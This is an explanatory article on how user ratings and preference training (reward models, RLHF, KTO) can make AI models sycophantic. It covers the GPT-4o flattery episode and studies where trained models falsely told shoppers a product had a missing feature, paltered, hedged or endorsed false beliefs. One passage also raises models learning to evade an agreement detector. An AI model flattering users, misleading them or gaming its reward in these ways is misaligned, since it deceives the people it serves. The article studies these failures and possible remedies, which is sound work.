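As the claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and barely changed in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers may have become more careful when a mistake could do harm, while the Chatbot Arena voters may have cared more about being right. People also preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear a different view.

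Like the regression, these results can't separate a reward for agreement from a penalty for disagreement. Given these results, the weighting claim looks plausible for Chatbot Arena voters with mistaken moral views but much less convincing for the other two groups. Even so, if most users in a data set are right, agreeing with them is nearly always rewarded, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn to agree with everyone.

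Inappropriate agreement also has sources other than preference data. The same study found that scoring rules for automated judges could increase it. Placing a user's profile directly before their question raised it by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. An assistant that flatters people therefore didn't necessarily learn to do so from raters.

### A protest against flattery

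The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Before releasing it, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs ratings, choices between replies and usage. The users seemed to like it. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update on April 24 and 25.

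The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a model that could find a way to approve of even a risky business idea, and a backlash from users who noticed. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

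In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account a few days later, the company said thumbs ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but could sometimes favour agreeable replies. Giving long-term satisfaction more weight may not solve that problem. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood by the affirming assistant than by the neutral one, and the gap grew with time.

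The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so the people in the trial may have liked those changes and put up with the flattery. The episode therefore doesn't prove that users reward flattery in private and denounce it in public. OpenAI has not published the size of the gain in ratings or separated the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. The case shows that good ratings can accompany a serious increase in sycophancy, but not how much of the increase came from the ratings.

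The protest was also surprising given the claim that users punish disagreeable assistants, since users complained loudly about one that was too agreeable. It fits the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which people slightly preferred the baseline chatbot to a more flattering one, and suggests that approval can fall quite sharply once flattery becomes obvious.

### A protest against coldness

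Four months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On August 7, 2025, it released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less effusive and sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users complained that the new model was cold and curt and asked for the old one back. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The following week, it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and that it had found no increase in sycophancy in its tests.

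OpenAI treated the problem as coldness rather than disagreement. That may have been right, since many users complained about the new model's personality and short replies. But people had also lost a familiar model without warning, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a fault on the first day had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Someone who complained that the new model was worse might have been reacting to any of these.

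The two protests show that some users notice and resent a change of manner in either direction. They suggest that people don't always want more agreement, and that not everyone would welcome a more reserved assistant. People may get used to a certain level of warmth and dislike any large departure from it. Or different people may have protested each time. Those who hated the flattery in April may have been content in August, when those who had enjoyed it complained.

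Neither protest shows how common its complaint was. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, so half a million angry people would have been one in a thousand. Public complaints also spread when others find them funny or shocking, as examples of absurd flattery are. Comparing the protests can't show whether coldness bothers people more than flattery, because the two changes differed in size and in what else came with them.

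The speed of OpenAI's response doesn't measure user opinion either. The company withdrew the flattering model from everyone in April, partly because it thought the behaviour was unsafe, but in August it gave paying users a choice. A choice makes sense if the people who protested in August were mostly different from those who protested in April. OpenAI had already acknowledged in April that no single default could suit everyone, and promised to let users pick from several personalities.

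## How ratings change what a model says

Ratings affect an assistant only through training. Users who mainly punish disagreement and users who mainly reward agreement may choose the agreeable reply equally often, yet training on their choices can produce different assistants. Two formulas show how this can happen in an idealised case. The first describes how a reward model learns scores from people's choices, and the second describes how those scores change the assistant.

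### What comparisons record

Reward models trained on preference comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score and uses the scores to predict which of two replies people will choose:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

P is a probability, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, people should choose A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 95% if it scores three points more. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

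The formula contains only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so comparisons can't show whether people liked both replies or hated both. Nor can they show where a neutral reply belongs unless some of the comparisons include one. The following scores are invented to illustrate this:

| Invented raters | Agreeing | Neutral | Disagreeing | Agreeing beats disagreeing | Agreeing beats neutral | Neutral beats disagreeing |
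|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly punish | +0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | 71% | 52% | 69% |
| Mainly reward | +0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 71% | 69% | 52% |

A developer who only compared agreeing replies with disagreeing ones would collect the same data from both groups. The resulting reward model would still score neutral replies, but only by extrapolating from their resemblance to other replies.

The reward model also infers how much better a reply is from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that how often a reply wins is different from how much better it is. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice might each win nearly every comparison, and so earn the same increase in score. Most data sets contain only one judgment of each pair, so the reward model has to estimate how often a reply would win from choices between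 other replies.

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly by asking five people how much they would pay for the better reply in more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Some developers already use graded preferences, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes most of their methods as ad hoc changes to the two-way formula.

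### From scores to replies

The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring replies while staying close to the base model, meaning the assistant as it was before this stage. Without that restraint, it might drift into ungrammatical text that happened to score well. If training worked perfectly, the result would be:

trained probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

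Here y is a possible reply, its base probability is how likely the base model was to give it, and r(y) is its score. β is the strength of optimisation. When β is zero the probabilities stay the same, and larger values favour high-scoring replies more strongly. (Some papers divide the reward by β instead, so a larger β means weaker optimisation.) Z is the sum of base probability × exp(β × r(y)) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

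Suppose the base model is equally likely to agree, stay neutral or disagree, and β is 2. The invented scores then give these results:

| | Agreeing | Neutral | Disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After training, raters mainly punish | 50% | 41% | 8% |
| After training, raters mainly reward | 73% | 15% | 12% |

In both cases agreement ends up six times as likely as disagreement, but the share of neutral replies differs. Punishment makes the model vaguer as well as more agreeable, while reward makes it flatter users at the expense of every other kind of reply. Counting only how often the assistant contradicted users would mostly hide this difference, because those rates are 8% and 12%.

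The first set of scores imitates the ratings in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, although their default assistant was not truly neutral.

Even raters who mainly punish disagreement won't necessarily produce a vague assistant. They slightly prefer agreement to neutrality, and strong optimisation magnifies that preference. At β = 10, their scores would lead to 73% agreement and 27% neutral replies. The result also depends on the base model. If it agreed 60% of the time, stayed neutral 5% and disagreed 35%, training at β = 2 would change those shares to 86%, 6% and 8%. Training an assistant that was seldom vague to begin with would mostly replace disagreement with agreement.

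The same asymmetry appears in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used in one of their experiments. The assistant writes several replies to a prompt, and training encourages those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. In a group with one reply of each kind, the neutral reply is above average if raters mainly punish and below average if they mainly reward.

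### Vagueness or good news

Studies of real models give mixed evidence on whether training makes them evasive. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined two small Llama models before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference-based training). The training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, a customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant had information about whether the cheapest product offered it. The table shows what Llama-3-8b claimed when the product lacked the feature.

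| Claim about the missing feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Uncertain | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| The product lacks it | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Reward seems to explain this better than punishment. Uncertain replies fell by three quarters, while honest ones fell by a little over half. If training had mainly punished bad news, uncertain replies should have fallen less than honest ones. The trained model gave false good news in most cases, and evaluators gave more than 80% of its replies full marks.

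Yet the same training made weasel words, such as "may help in some cases", 26.8% more common in the shop. Both results can be true because vague phrases can promote a product as well as avoid questions. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, increased by 57.8%. For example, a model might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

On political questions, weasel words increased by 9.8%, more than paltering (4.1%), unsupported claims (4.2%) or empty rhetoric (6.1%). Evasion may be the safer way to please people here because any definite answer will annoy someone, whereas a shopper wants to hear "yes". But human judges often disagreed about which replies had these faults, so the small differences between these increases may not be reliable.

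Reward models can also favour vagueness that people don't want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote replies to be either vaguer or more flattering, while changing as little else as possible. People and four reward models then chose between the versions. When the versions differed in vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people more than half the time, and they chose the vaguer version much more often than people did. They chose flattering versions about as often as people did.

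Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters may have penalised them less in the data that trained the reward models. If so, training could make an assistant vague even though people prefer the specific reply when they see both side by side. However, the questions in this test were about language processing research, so the vague replies lacked detail but did not avoid a disagreement. None of these studies compared how often a model agreed, disagreed and stayed neutral before and after training on feedback from users who mainly punish disagreement.

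### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. From the formula for the trained probabilities, they show that:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance. If the base model's agreeing replies tend to have higher values of exp(β × r) than its other replies, the covariance is positive and agreement becomes more common. If the covariance is negative, agreement becomes rarer.

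The covariance equals p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀), where p is the base model's rate of agreement and M₁ and M₀ are the average values of exp(β × r) for agreeing and other replies. For the invented raters who mainly punish, p is 1/3, M₁ is 1.22, M₀ is 0.60 and Z is 0.81. Dividing the covariance by Z gives an increase of 17 percentage points, from 33% to 50%, as in the table. If the base model almost never endorsed the false belief, p × (1 − p) would be close to zero, and only a very large reward for agreement could make much difference.

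Neutral replies count as not agreeing in this calculation. An assistant that replaced all its corrections with vague remarks would therefore show no increase in sycophancy, even though it would never tell users they were wrong.

The condition is simpler when optimisation is weak. Agreement then increases if agreeing replies have a higher average score than the others. Shapira and colleagues trace that difference in scores back to people's choices. For each pairing of an agreeing reply with a correction, they convert the probability p that people choose the agreeing reply to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, and 27% has −1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two replies' scores. So if the average log-odds over all the pairs is positive, agreeing replies have the higher average score, and weak optimisation will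 increase agreement.

To find out how often this happens, the team tested three public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. One user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

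The reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40%, and training a model on these scores would encourage falsehoods on those prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of instructions may also have changed the style of the replies, so an encouraging tone could explain some of the difference in scores.

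The test included no neutral replies, so it can't show whether the reward models rewarded agreement or punished correction. Adding some would be easy, because a reward model can score any reply without new human raters. Their scores would show whether neutral replies rank closer to agreement or to correction, at least for these reward models.

The scores did predict whether optimisation would make replies agree with the user more or less often. The researchers had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. They also found that a Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before, though they compared only one pair of models.

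Small biases can also build up during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model using a language model as the judge, with scoring rules that emphasised either values such as supportiveness and social harmony or their opposites. After 10 training steps, models trained to support these values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when it was in the same direction for all 20 values.

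Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that optimisation can magnify a bias in the reward, but it doesn't show that human raters have the same bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that human raters might favor agreement because some want to be supportive, while others share the user's mistake and think the correction is wrong. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. The Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims are consistent with this conjecture but do not prove it.

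### How a rare insult can count against honesty

Log-odds change steeply as a probability nears 0% or 100%, so one lopsided comparison can outweigh many close ones. Suppose people compare an agreeing reply with ten corrections. Nine are polite, and people choose the agreeing reply over each one 45% of the time. The tenth is insulting, and they choose the agreeing reply over it 94% of the time.

| Invented comparison | Agreeing reply wins | Log-odds |
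|---|---|---|
| Each of nine polite corrections | 45% | −0.20 |
| One insulting correction | 94% | +2.75 |
| Average of all ten | 49.9% | +0.09 |

On average, people choose a correction very slightly more often than agreement. But the average log-odds of choosing agreement are positive, so corrections have a lower average score than the agreeing reply, and weak optimisation would make the model agree more. A severe penalty for rudeness could therefore count against corrections in general, even among raters who mostly prefer to be corrected.

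The effect is small here and disappears under stronger optimisation. Suppose the base model agrees half the time and otherwise gives one of the ten corrections at random. Agreement never rises above 50.2%, and it falls below 50% once β exceeds about 0.3. After training at β = 2, the assistant agrees 43% of the time, corrects politely 57% of the time and almost never insults the user.

For that to happen, the assistant must be able to separate insulting corrections from polite ones. If it could learn only whether to correct people, and one correction in ten always came out as an insult, the average score would decide the outcome at any strength of optimisation. At β = 2, agreement would rise to 55%. Modern assistants control their tone well, so they are probably closer to the case where the assistant can separate the two.

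If users give low ratings to every correction of their own business plans, however tactful, training has no highly rated correction to reinforce. The assistant might then learn to stop correcting the plans while still correcting dates and spelling.

Shapira and colleagues give an opposite example, in which agreeing replies win most comparisons but a few lose so heavily that agreeing replies score lower on average. Weak training could therefore make a model agree less if its agreeing replies occasionally include absurd flattery that nearly everyone rejects.

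### Training on single ratings

Thumbs ratings and typed complaints apply to one reply at a time, so there is no pair of replies to compare. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train an assistant on such labels without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) based the method on the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people feel losses more than equal gains. In a 1992 estimate, a loss typically counted 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

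KTO assigns each labelled reply a value and trains the assistant to make the total as large as possible:

value of a good reply = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z))

value of a bad reply = λ_U × σ(β × (z − r))

In these formulas, r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the assistant is to give the reply than it was before training, not a rater's score. The reference point z measures how far the assistant has drifted overall, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) keeps each value within limits. β controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable replies count.

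The weights on good and bad labels, λ_D and λ_U, determine what share of good labels a reply needs for training to encourage it. If people label a reply good a fraction q of the time, KTO raises its probability when λ_D × q is greater than λ_U × (1 − q). More than half of the labels must be good if the weights are equal, and more than two thirds if bad labels count double. A correction that 60% of people welcome would therefore be encouraged with equal weights and discouraged with double-weighted bad labels, so a developer could build a negativity bias into training even if the raters had none.

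KTO gives good and bad examples equal weights by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally advise giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times as much total weight as bad ones. With ten bad examples for every good one, each good example would count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. They suggest favouring bad examples for tasks where avoiding harm matters more, such as preventing toxic replies.

Their tests show that the weights can affect reasoning as well as manners. Counting bad examples double lowered a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 30.5%, while counting good examples double lowered it to 45.3%. On school mathematics problems, favouring good examples lowered the score more, from 53.5% with equal weights to 43.0%, while favouring bad ones lowered it to 47.0%.

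The reporting claim matters more here than in comparisons, where the rater always chooses. In the earlier invented log, 900 satisfied users and 100 annoyed ones left nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. If all 1,000 had received the same correction, KTO with equal weights would discourage that reply, even though it pleased 90% of them. Following the advice on total weight would cancel this imbalance if annoyed users were equally over-represented for every kind of reply. If being contradicted made annoyed users especially likely to click, the correction would still get less credit than it deserved.

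Single ratings can also preserve the neutral point that comparisons lose. In the invented cases from earlier, the disagreeable reply scored 3.2 out of 5 and the flattering one 4.1, while the neutral one scored 4.0 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. If a developer counts 4 and above as good, KTO would encourage the neutral reply in the first case and discourage it in the second. But this depends heavily on the threshold. If 3 and above counted as good, KTO would encourage even the disagreeable reply.

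KTO also limits the influence of extreme cases. Once training has made an insulting reply very unlikely, further examples of it have almost no effect. But useful replies that are very hard for the assistant to learn may also have little effect on training. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts KTO to train models that write code and keeps the two weights.

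### Where the predictions can fail

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that learns them perfectly and an assistant that can adjust the probability of every reply separately. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and assistants generalise across prompts. For example, an assistant trained to stop correcting people's poetry might become more reluctant to correct their arithmetic, which the formula for a single prompt would not predict.

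People's choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model either. The model requires log-odds to add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-reply case that breaks this rule. In it, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores put agreement 0.07 below correction, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement. Whitfill and Slocum found that the amounts people would pay clustered more tightly around the middle than the model implies.

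If the preference for agreement is strong enough, agreement still gets a higher average score despite such errors. If every probability lies between 10% and 90%, and the model's predictions are off by an average of 2 percentage points, a bound proved by Shapira and colleagues guarantees this when the average log-odds for agreement exceed 0.22. That would mean winning about 56% of the time if all pairs were alike. Below that threshold, agreement might still score higher, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

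Strong optimisation can reverse the prediction even with a perfect reward model, because its effect depends heavily on the best replies of each kind. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 4. The corrections average 0.4, so weak optimisation favours agreement. Once β exceeds about 0.5, the excellent correction outweighs the mediocre ones and agreement declines. If an assistant sometimes finds a correction people love, weak training could make it less honest and strong training could make it more honest. This sensitivity to the highest-scoring replies is dangerous when a reward model mistakenly gives a few flattering replies very high scores.

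Developers also rarely train on approval alone, as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update showed. Suppose a developer adds an accuracy check to the scores of the raters who mainly punish, and the check gives the disagreeing reply one extra point for being correct. The scores become +0.1 for agreeing, 0 for neutral and +0.2 for disagreeing. Although the raters would dislike being contradicted just as much as before, training at β = 2 from three equally likely replies would now make disagreement the most common, at 40%, compared with 33% for agreement and 27% for neutrality.

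## Ways to make honest disagreement cost an assistant less

Adding an accuracy check to the reward can outweigh raters' dislike of being contradicted, but only where developers can check the answer. Developers can also change how the assistant words corrections, who rates its responses and when, how they calculate the reward, what they tell automated graders, and what policies they publish. Much of the evidence on these remedies comes from small models or simulated users, and most of the remedies have drawbacks.

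### Kinder wording

If users object mainly to the tone of a correction, a warmer tone should recover most of the lost approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether developers can add warmth without losing accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but to keep every factual detail the same.

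The models learned the manner but made more mistakes. The researchers tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions, where the original models had been wrong 4% to 35% of the time. The table shows how much error rates rose, depending on what the user added to the question.

| Added to the question | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
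| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for plain questions and for questions with added admiration fall below that range. The warm models did worse even when the user expressed no opinion, so deference was only part of the problem.

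Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except the smallest, which lost some knowledge. Warmth therefore seems to have caused most of the damage. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, did less harm and did so less consistently.

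Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from human writing that warm people soften the truth. If so, developers might avoid the problem by training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. The researchers did not test this. They also did not ask users how much they liked the warm models, so the study measures only the drawbacks of warmth.

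In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from receptiveness, which means showing that one has understood and considered another person's view, even while disagreeing with it. A receptive critic might acknowledge the other person's reasons, point out common ground and avoid sounding too certain. The researchers took 100 replies, half written by people and half by language models, that told someone on a Reddit forum they had behaved badly. They had models rewrite each reply to be more receptive without changing the verdict, and 200 participants compared the versions.

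Participants rated the rewritten human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, among participants who agreed that the person had behaved badly, so they weren't simply favoring the gentler reply because they took it for a more lenient verdict. Rewriting replies written by models raised their ratings by only 0.13 points.

Models' replies were already much more receptive than people's, which probably explains the difference. Tact can help a harsh critic a lot, but a polite assistant already gets most of that benefit. In the first two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who found that friendliness didn't offset disapproval, affirming replies scored 0.64 and 0.46 points higher than disapproving ones. If Isley's results are comparable, better wording would close between a fifth and just over a quarter of that gap. The comparison is rough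 because Isley's participants were onlookers who saw both versions side by side. In Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars, agreement reduced users' irritation, but praise had no significant effect on it. These results suggest that much of the remaining penalty is for the disagreement itself.

Making a model more tactful can also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflicts in the user's own words and in a neutral third-person account, then compared how much each model blamed the user. A score of 0.5 means the model favoured neither version, and a higher score means it was more lenient when the user told the story. Instructions to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. At 0.56, telling the story helped the user more often than it hurt, by 12 percentage points.

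Separating the two tasks avoided nearly all of this. The model first wrote its reply, then revised the manner while keeping its original judgment. Both models became much more receptive, while their scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. This is the best evidence that an assistant can be both tactful and independent, at least when giving moral advice. Given the 0.13 points, though, a developer shouldn't expect ratings to improve much.

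### Rating after the outcome

A user who resents a correction may value it more after learning it was right. Caprini and colleagues planned to compare ratings before and after people learn the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings given with hindsight.

In a simulated shop, a customer asks an assistant about some products, decides whether to buy one and rates the assistant. In ordinary training, the rating comes straight after the decision. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates what happens next before the customer gives a rating. For example, the customer might find that a new television lacks the 8K resolution they wanted. A language model also plays the customer and gives all the ratings used in training.

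The team then had 200 people shop with small Llama models trained with one of the two methods. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their purchase met their needs. The benefit of a decision was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
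|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally, although one led them to much worse decisions. The problem with immediate ratings in this shop was therefore that buyers gave the better assistant no credit for accuracy until they saw what they had bought. They barely penalized it for honest bad news.

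The customers had no mistaken belief to defend and no pride at stake, so the result may not carry over to someone whose business plan an assistant has criticised. That person might resent the criticism even after it proved correct. Ratings given in hindsight can also fail to credit the most valuable advice. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so an assistant that had talked them out of a bad purchase got no extra credit for it. Likewise, someone who heeds a warning about a loan seldom finds out what would have happened otherwise.

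Simulation could fill some of these gaps. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, provided it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user. An assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But a simulator that shared a common misconception would still reward assistants for endorsing it. Real outcomes, on the other hand, depend partly on luck, so good advice sometimes turns out badly and an angry user may blame the adviser.

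### Raters who did not ask the question

Shapira and colleagues expect training to produce less sycophancy if different people write the prompts and judge the replies. Someone who states a false belief in a prompt usually holds it, so they are likely to mistake a correction for an error. A separate judge may not hold the belief and can then recognise that the correction is right.

Independent raters would help more with unusual mistakes than with popular ones. Suppose people who hold a mistaken belief choose the reply that agrees with it 70% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that reply 40% of the time. If users who hold the belief rate replies to their own prompts, the agreeing reply wins 70% of comparisons. If strangers rate the replies instead, it wins 46% when one in five of them holds the belief and 61% when seven in ten do.

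They would make no difference when people know the user is wrong but prefer agreement because it seems supportive. Shapira and colleagues offer their expectation as a conjecture and did not test it. A developer could test it by collecting both kinds of rating on the same replies and training a model on each kind.

On moral questions, strangers may not agree on what needs correcting. When the top Reddit comment and a model had both judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, Isley's participants disagreed 27% of the time. Strangers also know less about what the user needed.

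Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that developers sort existing comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, then change how much each group counts in training. This would not require new raters, and cases in which people rightly preferred agreement would be less likely to outweigh cases that called for a correction. However, someone would have to judge the validity of all those claims, and the researchers did not train a model on the rebalanced data.

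### A penalty for agreeing

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and subtract something from the score of replies that endorse a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making such replies more common:

corrected score = r − λ × A

λ = ln(M₁ / M₀) / β, or zero if that is negative

As before, A is 1 for replies that endorse the false belief, and M₁ and M₀ are the average values of exp(β × r) for agreeing and other replies. The penalty λ lowers r for agreeing replies until the two averages are equal. This changes the result of ordinary training less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement.

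The effect on honesty depends on what the raters were reacting to. Of the two invented groups in the previous section, one mainly punishes disagreement and the other mainly rewards agreement. If the model again starts out equally likely to agree, stay neutral or disagree, and β is 2, the formula gives a penalty of 0.35 for the first group and 0.85 for the second.

| After training | Agreeing | Neutral | Disagreeing |
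|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mainly punish, no penalty | 50% | 41% | 8% |
| Raters mainly punish, with penalty | 33% | 55% | 11% |
| Raters mainly reward, no penalty | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Raters mainly reward, with penalty | 33% | 37% | 30% |

When raters mainly reward agreement, the penalty nearly restores the original mixture. But when they mainly punish disagreement, the penalty replaces flattery with vagueness, and the model still disagrees only a third as often as it did before training. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of rater they had, and they can't learn that from comparisons without neutral replies.

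The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement. This can be hard because users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and an assistant can agree by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues point out that a detector may confuse neutrality with soft endorsement. During training, the assistant could learn to exploit such mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief in words the detector misses.

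Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when choosing the best of several replies. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer must know when it is. A developer who knows this could instead reward the reply that corrects the belief, which would discourage vagueness as well as agreement.

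### Instructions for automated graders

Developers increasingly have language models grade replies against a written rubric, which could keep human vanity out of the grading, but a carelessly written rubric can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

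The team used these rubrics in the training experiment described earlier, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Models trained with rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for rubrics that emphasised the opposites and 37.89% for a neutral rubric. Emphasising the values therefore added about 2 percentage points, and emphasising the opposites removed about 1. The final gap between the two was 2.95 points overall and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

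These effects are modest, even for values picked to produce them. Still, the rubric for social harmony shows that a developer could catch some problems by reading the instructions. A better rubric might ask graders to reward both supporting the person and correcting the claim, but the study did not test this wording.

Graders that look for flattery can mistake a receptive tone for sycophancy. Common measures of social sycophancy count validation, indirect language, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing. When Isley and colleagues made human replies more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the replies scored considerably higher on these measures. A developer who trained against such measures could end up with an assistant that was ruder but no more honest, and users would rate it lower.

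*FIGS* (2026) describes a way to check whether a grader responds to a reply's conclusion or only to its warmth. For each of 50 prompts, a model wrote two replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One ended with the conclusion the facts supported, and the other agreed with the user regardless. A grader that scores the two alike is responding only to warmth. The pairs would also be useful for testing human raters, because any preference between the two replies would have to come from the conclusion.

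### What developers tell their models

A published policy can set out what the people who train an assistant should do when approval and honesty conflict, though it can't change what raters like. OpenAI's policy is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Its rules include "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reports that the company wanted its models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not to hand out praise.

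OpenAI announced these aims before it released the flattering GPT-4o update, which it had not tested for sycophancy. A written rule may make little difference unless someone checks whether the model follows it.

Developers also want assistants to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. These aims are compatible with candour in principle, but the researchers' results suggest that a company can't simply train a model for warmth and assume it will stay candid.

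### Contradicting people who are right

A developer can make an assistant disagree more by training it to hold its position, but it may then ignore good reasons to change its mind. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user merely objected. They then checked whether the models would still abandon a wrong answer when shown evidence against it.

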